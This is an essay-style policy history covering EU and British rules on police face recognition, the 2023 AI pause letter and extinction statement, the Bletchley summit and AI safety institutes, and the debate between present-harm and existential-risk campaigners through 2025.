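The claim is more plausible than it looks from the signature count, because EU policy had started to shift long before the petition closed. A draft of the EU's AI Act that leaked in mid-April 2021 did not ban police from using face recognition in public. Forty members of Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for a ban. The official proposal, published on 21 April, moved in the direction campaigners wanted by prohibiting live use by police, with exceptions. The letter is a likelier cause of the change than the petition, which had barely begun, although Reclaim Your Face had been urging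 politicians to act. Commission staff may also have been planning the change already.

In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a much broader ban, covering all automated recognition of people in public spaces, whether by face, voice or gait, and regardless of who used it. Their leaders warned that remote identification in these spaces would mean "the end of anonymity". Parliament came close to this position in June 2023, when it voted 499 to 28 for a version of the AI Act that banned all live remote identification in public. National governments insisted on exceptions for the police, and negotiators agreed on a compromise that December.

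The compromise is in Article 5 of the act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
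- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even these uses are illegal until a country passes its own law permitting them. Police then need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They must be looking for a specific person, and they can't take action that harms someone's legal position based only on the software's output. None of these conditions depends on an error rate, so the ban would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

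A separate clause prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or security footage. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. Parliament added it after the American company Clearview AI had built a search engine for police from billions of online photos.

The main gap in the police ban is that it covers only live use. If officers film a demonstration and search for the faces a week later, Article 5 does not prohibit it. The act classes such searches as "high-risk", so police can run them under certain conditions. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence that none of the three exceptions covers, so whether Article 5 prohibits the searches depends largely on how soon police run them. The act counts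 "limited short delays" as real time, to stop police from getting round the ban by waiting briefly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but left both face recognition clauses unchanged, including the ban on live use. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also delayed the high-risk rules that cover remote biometric identification by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those rules include the safeguards for later searches.

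### Britain expands first and legislates later

British police began testing live face recognition in 2016. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, and because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. In response, police forces rewrote their policies and kept using the technology. By February 2026 it had spread across police forces and private companies without any specific law on its use, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026).

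The government opened a consultation on a new law on 4 December 2025, but it had already decided the law's purpose. According to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), a minister said the government wanted to support the technology's "adoption with a clearer legal framework". The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office had promised a response within twelve weeks, but the government took almost nine months.

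Digital rights groups pressed for limits during the wait. Their joint letter in June, covered in Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026), set out the minimum protections they would accept. Statewatch advised the government not to copy the EU's AI Act, whose safeguards it considered vague and easy to get round.

The response came on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a law setting out specific powers and duties, and an independent oversight body with the power to enforce standards. According to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police would have to show that their use of facial recognition was proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the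 rules, the oversight body could seek a court order to stop it using the technology.

The same announcement promoted the technology. The government had spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, had led to 173 arrests in six months, and police reported that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5 percent from the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

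The requirement to test for bias responded to a real problem. In December 2025 the government had published tests of the software that police use to search stored photos, carried out by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9 percent.

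The Guardian reported that police chiefs had known of the bias since 2024 and had raised the matching threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In 2027, forces can start using a replacement that the Home Office describes as "highly accurate and without bias". If that is true, the government will have answered the campaigners' complaint about bias while making the technology more useful to the police.

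William Webster, the government's independent adviser on biometrics and surveillance cameras, said that live face recognition was intrusive and conflicted directly with people's rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). He welcomed the plans, but asked how the law would define necessary and proportionate use and whether the new watchdog would have enough money and staff.

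On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new rules. Three days later Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a new trial in which 100 London police officers were using handheld devices to scan faces on the street. An EU country must pass a law before its police can use live face recognition, whereas Britain's Parliament will vote on a system that police have already bought and come to rely on. This makes lock-in more likely, because a ban would now mean giving up working cameras and the arrests that come from them.

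## The 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit

Face recognition campaigners objected to products that the police were already using. In 2023, the signatories of two open letters warned about the most capable AI models, and worried most about what later versions might do. Within eight months of the first letter, Britain had held an international summit on the subject, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and both governments had announced institutes to test new models. The first letter's signatories had mainly wanted AI companies to pause their work, but no leading company had done so.

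The letters followed two launches by the American company OpenAI. It released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it in the first week. GPT-4, a far more capable model, came out the following March.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter, which reaches most of the press a week later |
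| 29 March | Britain publishes its "pro-innovation" white paper on AI |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies at the White House |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
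| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeats the extinction warning |
| 30 October | Biden signs his executive order |
| 1 and 2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

### A request for six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but the institute had meant to keep it under embargo for longer. Someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, and by 5 May the institute had 27,565.

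The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The rules would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could continue other AI research and keep selling existing products.

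The letter also contained a longer list of requests that got less attention, including new regulators for AI, tracking of powerful models and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify AI-generated material, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

A pause was difficult in practice partly because there was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the amount of computation used in training, so that a pause would cover any training run above a set limit. That would have worked if OpenAI had disclosed how much computation it had used for GPT-4.

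Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had advised on the text and signed it. So did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Three researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind were among the prominent signatories, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Signing would have been hard for them because the letter blamed their "out-of-control race" for the danger. The letter also made the moral objection that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to build machines that might replace people, which would hold even if the models turned out to be safe.

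AI companies kept developing new models. Hurst's *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* cites Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, both released that summer. Neither was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so those two companies may have stayed within the letter's terms without meaning to. Google more clearly did not pause. It said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and when it released Gemini in December, it claimed that the model beat GPT-4 on most tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

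### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, had not signed the pause letter. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, but he did not propose a policy. His departure was "exit" in Hirschman's sense, though a friendly one, since he said Google had acted responsibly. He was 75 and gave up little by leaving, but few people could match his authority on the subject.

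Three days later Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Biden dropped in. The White House had probably arranged the meeting before Hinton's news broke, because four chief executives can rarely all meet on three days' notice.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center checked each signature by email or personal contact and so avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

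The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to "open up discussion", according to the statement's preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They were able to recruit the heads of the companies largely because the statement, in Entman's terms, defined a problem and ranked its importance but did not name a cause or a remedy. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it without agreeing to do anything differently, and governments that adopted it could choose their own remedy.

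### From "low probability" to "catastrophic"

Britain's policy documents from that year show how the government described AI risk before and after the letters. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) came out on 29 March, the day the pause letter made headlines. Officials had been working on it since at least 2022, when they published an earlier version for comment, so the letter cannot have influenced it.

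In the white paper, officials treated the dangers of AI as depending on how people use it. They illustrated them with six invented cases. In one, a lender's biased software offers people different terms because of their race or sex. In another, a chatbot recommends a dangerous activity it has found online and the user gets hurt. The others concerned deepfake pornography, snooping household devices, disinformation and cyberattacks. Officials mentioned existential risk in a box on how the government might assess risks, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger for a central team to monitor. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, introduced the plan to Parliament by talking about growth, jobs and discoveries (Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial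 Intelligence Regulation White Paper*).

Seven months later the government's priorities had changed. On 26 October it published three papers for the summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the summit would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, and on loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own against human intentions. Bias, crime and election disruption, which were closer to the white paper's examples, were now additional topics. Officials had also begun to treat certain models as risky in themselves, whatever people used them for. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper, covered only frontier models and left out powerful systems built for narrower tasks.

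The papers were more cautious than the extinction statement. The discussion paper did not represent government policy, and its expert reviewers included both Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts the extinction warnings. It called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage quoted in *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*. A companion paper from the Government Office for Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models, as quoted in DailyAI's *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios*. This is a weak claim, since one can seldom rule out anything about a technology that doesn't exist yet. But officials had changed their emphasis since March, when they called the probability low.

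A fortnight before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). He largely succeeded. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that would have been unusual in a diplomatic text a year earlier. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

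The proposed remedy changed much less than the description of the problem. In the white paper, Donelan had warned against "rushing to legislate too early". In October, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). The Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, nearly the white paper's wording. It encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans but did not oblige them to do anything, and it did not mention a pause.

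The discussion paper also repeated the white paper's argument about trust. In March, ministers had warned that people who did not trust AI would not use it and would miss its benefits. The discussion paper called a loss of trust the "overarching risk" because it could permanently deny people those benefits. Schiff had found American officials using the word "trustworthy" in much the same way a few years earlier.

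### Whether the letters triggered the summit

Officials openly credited the extinction statement, which they had not done for the campaigns on weapons or face recognition. The UK government's 7 June announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), refers to the experts' warning of "last week". Sunak read out the whole statement in his October speech and said that leaders had a duty to act because the warnings came from many of the largest AI companies. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the danger and that some experts thought it would never arise.

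Von der Leyen referred to the extinction warning in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, and spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide AI responsibly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*. She proposed an international panel of experts on AI, as Sunak did six weeks later. The warning can't have produced her main policy, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. Both leaders had their own plans, and a warning from famous scientists made those plans easier to promote, so their praise for it is better evidence that they found it useful than that it changed their minds.

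The order of events also counts against giving the extinction statement sole credit. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement. The four then issued a joint statement saying they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", as Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported. The Government Office for Science had begun the research for its summit paper in April, after the pause letter but well before the extinction statement (UK government, 2023). Britain had announced an AI taskforce earlier still, in mid-March.

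The eight days between the Center for AI Safety's statement and Sunak's announcement were long enough to write a press release promising a conference, though they would have been too short to prepare a weapons directive. The announcement contained no draft declaration, no guest list and no date more exact than "this autumn". Sunak made it on a visit to Washington to meet Biden, and he would have wanted something to announce there whatever the Center did. The statement may have determined what he announced, but nobody can show this without an earlier plan for the visit to compare.

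The pause letter prompted politicians to propose a summit seven weeks before Sunak announced one, though they did not suggest that Britain host it. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply to the letter. They disagreed with its more alarming passages but shared some of the concern, and asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a global summit on very powerful AI.

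The letters probably influenced the summit's subject more than Britain's decision to hold it. The content of government policy changed substantially between March and November, towards the campaigners' view, and officials cited the letters while making the change. The evidence that the letters affected the summit's date is weaker.

### ChatGPT, the companies, the advisers and Brexit

The new models are the most obvious rival explanation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed scientists and politicians at the same time, and both letters might have been results of that alarm. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, and linked the mood to both the extinction letter and the arrival of advanced chatbots. The white paper appeared only two weeks after GPT-4, so officials must have written most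 of it before they had seen the model. Some of the difference between March and November therefore reflects how quickly the white paper went out of date, and officials would have had to revise it even if nobody had signed either letter.

But better chatbots could just as well have led to a summit about jobs, copyright or disinformation, all of which people were complaining about that spring. For loss of control to come first, someone had to argue that it mattered more.

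The AI companies were well placed to make that argument. Their heads met Sunak, then signed the extinction statement, and two of them supplied quotations for his summit announcement. Sceptics suspected that they preferred to discuss remote dangers because this made their products look impressive and distracted attention from present harms. The record is more mixed. Altman asked the US Senate in May to license the most powerful models, which would have restricted his own company, though perhaps less than its smaller competitors. But Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, complained to Hurst of heavy lobbying by large technology companies against the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Company influence explains why the British response was voluntary better than it explains the choice of subject. Even on voluntary measures, Sunak's party needed little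 persuading, because it had favoured light regulation for years.

Some people who shared the campaigners' concerns were also joining the government. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that the world should slow the race towards "God-like AI". In June the government put him in charge of its taskforce. Reporters in London and Washington wrote about officials and advisers with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described "a small army" of them dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached the technology. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the campaigns, because they belonged to the same networks as the organisers of the letters, and public alarm about AI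 made ministers more willing to appoint them.

Britain's diplomatic ambitions came before any of this. One of the white paper's three aims was already to strengthen the country's position as a "global leader in AI". The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* pointed out that since leaving the EU, Britain had no seat on the Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials discussed technology policy. Sunak went to Washington hoping for a global AI regulator based in Britain and an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory (ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023)). Days later he told technology leaders that he wanted his country to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). The June announcement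 presented Brexit as an advantage that let Britain move faster.

Sunak had a solution, British leadership, before he had settled on a problem for it to solve, which is a pattern Kingdon described. The risk of extinction from AI suited him because it was global, no other government had yet taken the lead on it, and it did not require him to pass any laws at home. This seems to explain why the summit took place in Britain better than anything in the letters does, but it doesn't explain why a cautious prime minister felt safe talking about human extinction. He needed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies to have talked about it first.

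### How the American order came about

Biden's order of 30 October had a longer history and a wider range of authors. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" that dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised Biden they would test their models before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated material. The White House said the same day that it was preparing an executive order.

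The finished order gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, on subjects including civil rights, workers and visas for AI specialists. Its best-known section used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of models above a certain computing threshold to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, and the Commerce Department had to write guidance on watermarks.

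Several of these measures, including tracking powerful models and computing power, match items on the pause letter's longer list. But specialists had been discussing them for years, and the companies had already accepted testing and watermarks in July. The institute's staff and the White House may have drawn on the same existing proposals. That December, journalists reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close links to the national security agencies, had helped shape the reporting rules. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism.

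Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the order, did not credit the letters when he explained it to the Associated Press. He said Biden had been impressed and alarmed by fake images of himself and by cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it had given him plenty more to worry about. Aides like to tell such stories, and a film is unlikely to be the reason for a hundred pages of instructions to federal agencies. Still, Reed's account supports the idea that the order grew out of many concerns, of which extinction was at most one.

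The summit had a more visible effect on the date of Biden's executive order. He signed it two days before the summit began, and Harris described it in a speech in London on the first day. Britain hoped to lead the world at the meeting, so American officials had an obvious reason to bring a policy of their own.

### What the campaigners claimed

The Future of Life Institute judged that its campaign had started the debate but failed to stop the race. Six months after the letter, it listed a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress and "emergency White House meetings" among the developments since (Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023)). Some signatories who contributed to the article were encouraged. Russell wrote that governments had finally read a warning they had ignored since 1951. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and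 frequent critic of AI companies, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed.

A year after the letter, the institute's executive director welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, Biden's order and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*). He listed the government measures among the events of the past year, without saying that the letter had caused them. The institute had been less careful the previous autumn, when it claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", although Bostrom's and Russell's books, the 2015 conference circuit and ChatGPT had already contributed to that conversation.

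Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute had urged its organisers to invite China, to agree on how severe and urgent the risks were, and to accept the need for urgent government intervention, including "hard law". Britain invited China, though it may have intended to anyway. The summit's declaration largely met the request on severity, but no participant committed to legislation.

### The institutes and the summits

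In the June announcement, the UK government said the British taskforce would "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", with £100 million to spend. Under Hogarth, its purpose shifted to looking for dangerous capabilities in the companies' models, and it hired researchers to do this. It was then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October, Sunak announced that Britain would have the world's first AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's staff and work. He argued that only the organisations developing AI were testing it for safety, and that governments should not let them mark "their own homework".

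Britain's AI Safety Institute could ask for access to new models but had no legal power to demand it. At Bletchley, several leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. This was much weaker than the audits proposed in the pause letter, under which developers could not go ahead until auditors were satisfied that a system was safe. The institute could report a problem, but the company would decide what to do about it.

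On 1 November, Harris announced an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it too depended largely on the companies' cooperation.

The summit also led to an international scientific report, loosely modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. Bengio, who had signed both letters, chaired the report, and 30 governments nominated experts to advise him. South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, followed by France in February 2025 and India in February 2026, and "safety" became less prominent in the title each time. Britain and the United States have since also dropped the word from the names of their AI institutes.

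## The dispute over which AI risks matter, 2023 to 2025

The argument over the word "safety" began within days of the pause letter. Many researchers who had spent years studying bias, surveillance and working conditions thought that warnings about extinction would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing. In 2025, these researchers and the safety campaigners both lost ground in Washington and London to politicians who mainly worried that their country would fall behind. In the American states, though, the two groups often ended up on the same side.

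### The critics' letters

On 31 March 2023, the pause letter drew a reply from four researchers who had worked on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. One of them was Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data to train models, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

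The letter's signatories feared what a powerful enough system might do, but Gebru and colleagues also disagreed with them about causes. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" blamed the machine, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products produce, none of which a six-month pause on larger models would have done.

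The largest protest came on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, announced an open letter to Rishi Sunak from more than 100 organisations and experts. The Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their own examples of harm were being "fired from your job by algorithm" and being unfairly profiled for a loan because of your postcode. The government's white paper had included a very similar loan example in March, so the critics were partly asking ministers to return to their own earlier description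 of the problem.

The letter came too late to change the summit, because the government had published the agenda for the opening day two weeks earlier. One of that day's four sessions on risk dealt with harms to society such as bias and threats to democracy. The organisers said they did not mean to play down these harms, but thought existing international talks and national policies were better suited to dealing with them. This was a reasonable division of the work, but British policy at the time left such harms to existing regulators without any new law.

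### Who coined "frontier AI"

Some critics also objected to the summit's vocabulary. Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, complained that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the government had let the industry set the agenda. He was probably wrong about the coinage, since news reports, many of them Chinese, were using the phrase by 2018 to mean simply advanced AI. It became associated with danger in July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, a few of them from OpenAI, proposed rules for frontier models. In a blog post that month, he and two colleagues defined these as highly capable models that "could have dangerous capabilities" sufficient to severely threaten public safety. The UK government used their definition word for word when it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce that September.

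Borrowing by officials is rarely this easy to trace. This case supports part of Stilgoe's complaint, because OpenAI staff had helped write the July paper and OpenAI had published it on its website, although most of the paper's authors worked elsewhere.

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that the term "frontier AI" was harmful and that people should reject it. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier attacked the metaphor, linking America's drive to conquer its western frontier to racism, violence and exploitation. They acknowledged that civil liberties campaigners had also used the metaphor when naming the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The objections had little effect. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies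 that adopted the term, and the British government used it again at the Seoul summit in 2024. The term has since entered American law.

### What the safety campaigners answered

On the same day as Gebru and colleagues' statement, the Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It noted that it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI.

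In *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the Center for AI Safety backed three proposals aimed at present harms. Two came from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. They would make AI companies legally liable for harm and let regulators examine how the companies design and train their models. The third, from the draft AI Act, would let people override automated decisions. The Center argued that the same law could reduce both present and future harms. For example, a company that has to pay when its model discriminates against job applicants has a reason to test the model more carefully in general. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others similarly argued in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that addressing present and future harms was "not a question of either/or".

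The two camps also overlapped more than their public quarrel suggested. *Why They're Worried* (2023) drew on interviews with people who had signed the pause letter, several of whom were troubled by the treatment of poorly paid workers who label training data. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) called the picture of two opposing camps a caricature.

None of this fully answers the objection, because a two-day summit has room for only a few subjects, even if those attending care about both kinds of harm. The record outside Bletchley is more reassuring. Biden's executive order, signed that week, dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and workers. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that month that talk of extinction diverted resources and legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, had received $1.33 million from the Ford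 Foundation in August, its largest grant from that source. But ChatGPT had raised interest in all AI issues, and nobody knows how much more the critics would have received without the extinction warnings.

### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

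One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

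People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read.

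The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few striking results can be expected by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

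The experiments can't show what happens inside governments. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading five headlines, but the warnings of 2023 went on for months. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable or a regulator hiring ten people must prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

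Public opinion may also be the wrong place to look for crowding out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public for long. The warnings of 2023 seem to have influenced mainly political leaders. If they crowded anything out, it was probably in the choice of summit subjects and the hiring of staff for new institutes, which surveys of voters do not measure.

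### A race to win

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement order of 23 January, which committed the government to enhancing American dominance in AI. It directed agencies to rescind what they had done under Biden. These changes ended companies' duty to report on their largest models and removed the basis for much of the work on civil rights, so both sides of the 2023 dispute lost something they had wanted.

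On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to build. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. R1's release was a focusing event for anyone worried about China, but it can't have caused the revocation, which had been promised six months earlier. Military competition was already a standard theme in the American AI documents that Schiff studied, so the frame that returned to the top of the agenda in 2025 was an older one, in which the problem was losing a race and regulation was one of the causes.

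The change was clear at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 governments, including China's, endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered jobs, energy use and unequal access to the technology. The declaration was closer to what the 100 organisations had asked Sunak for than anything agreed at Bletchley. The United States and Britain, whose governments had done most to promote the Bletchley agenda, refused to sign it.

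The British government said the text did not deal adequately with national security and lacked "practical clarity", as Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had neglected the risks of advanced AI. Critics had also called the Bletchley summit a "missed opportunity", but for giving those risks too much attention.

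### What the renamed institutes kept

Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office. It would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a government statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

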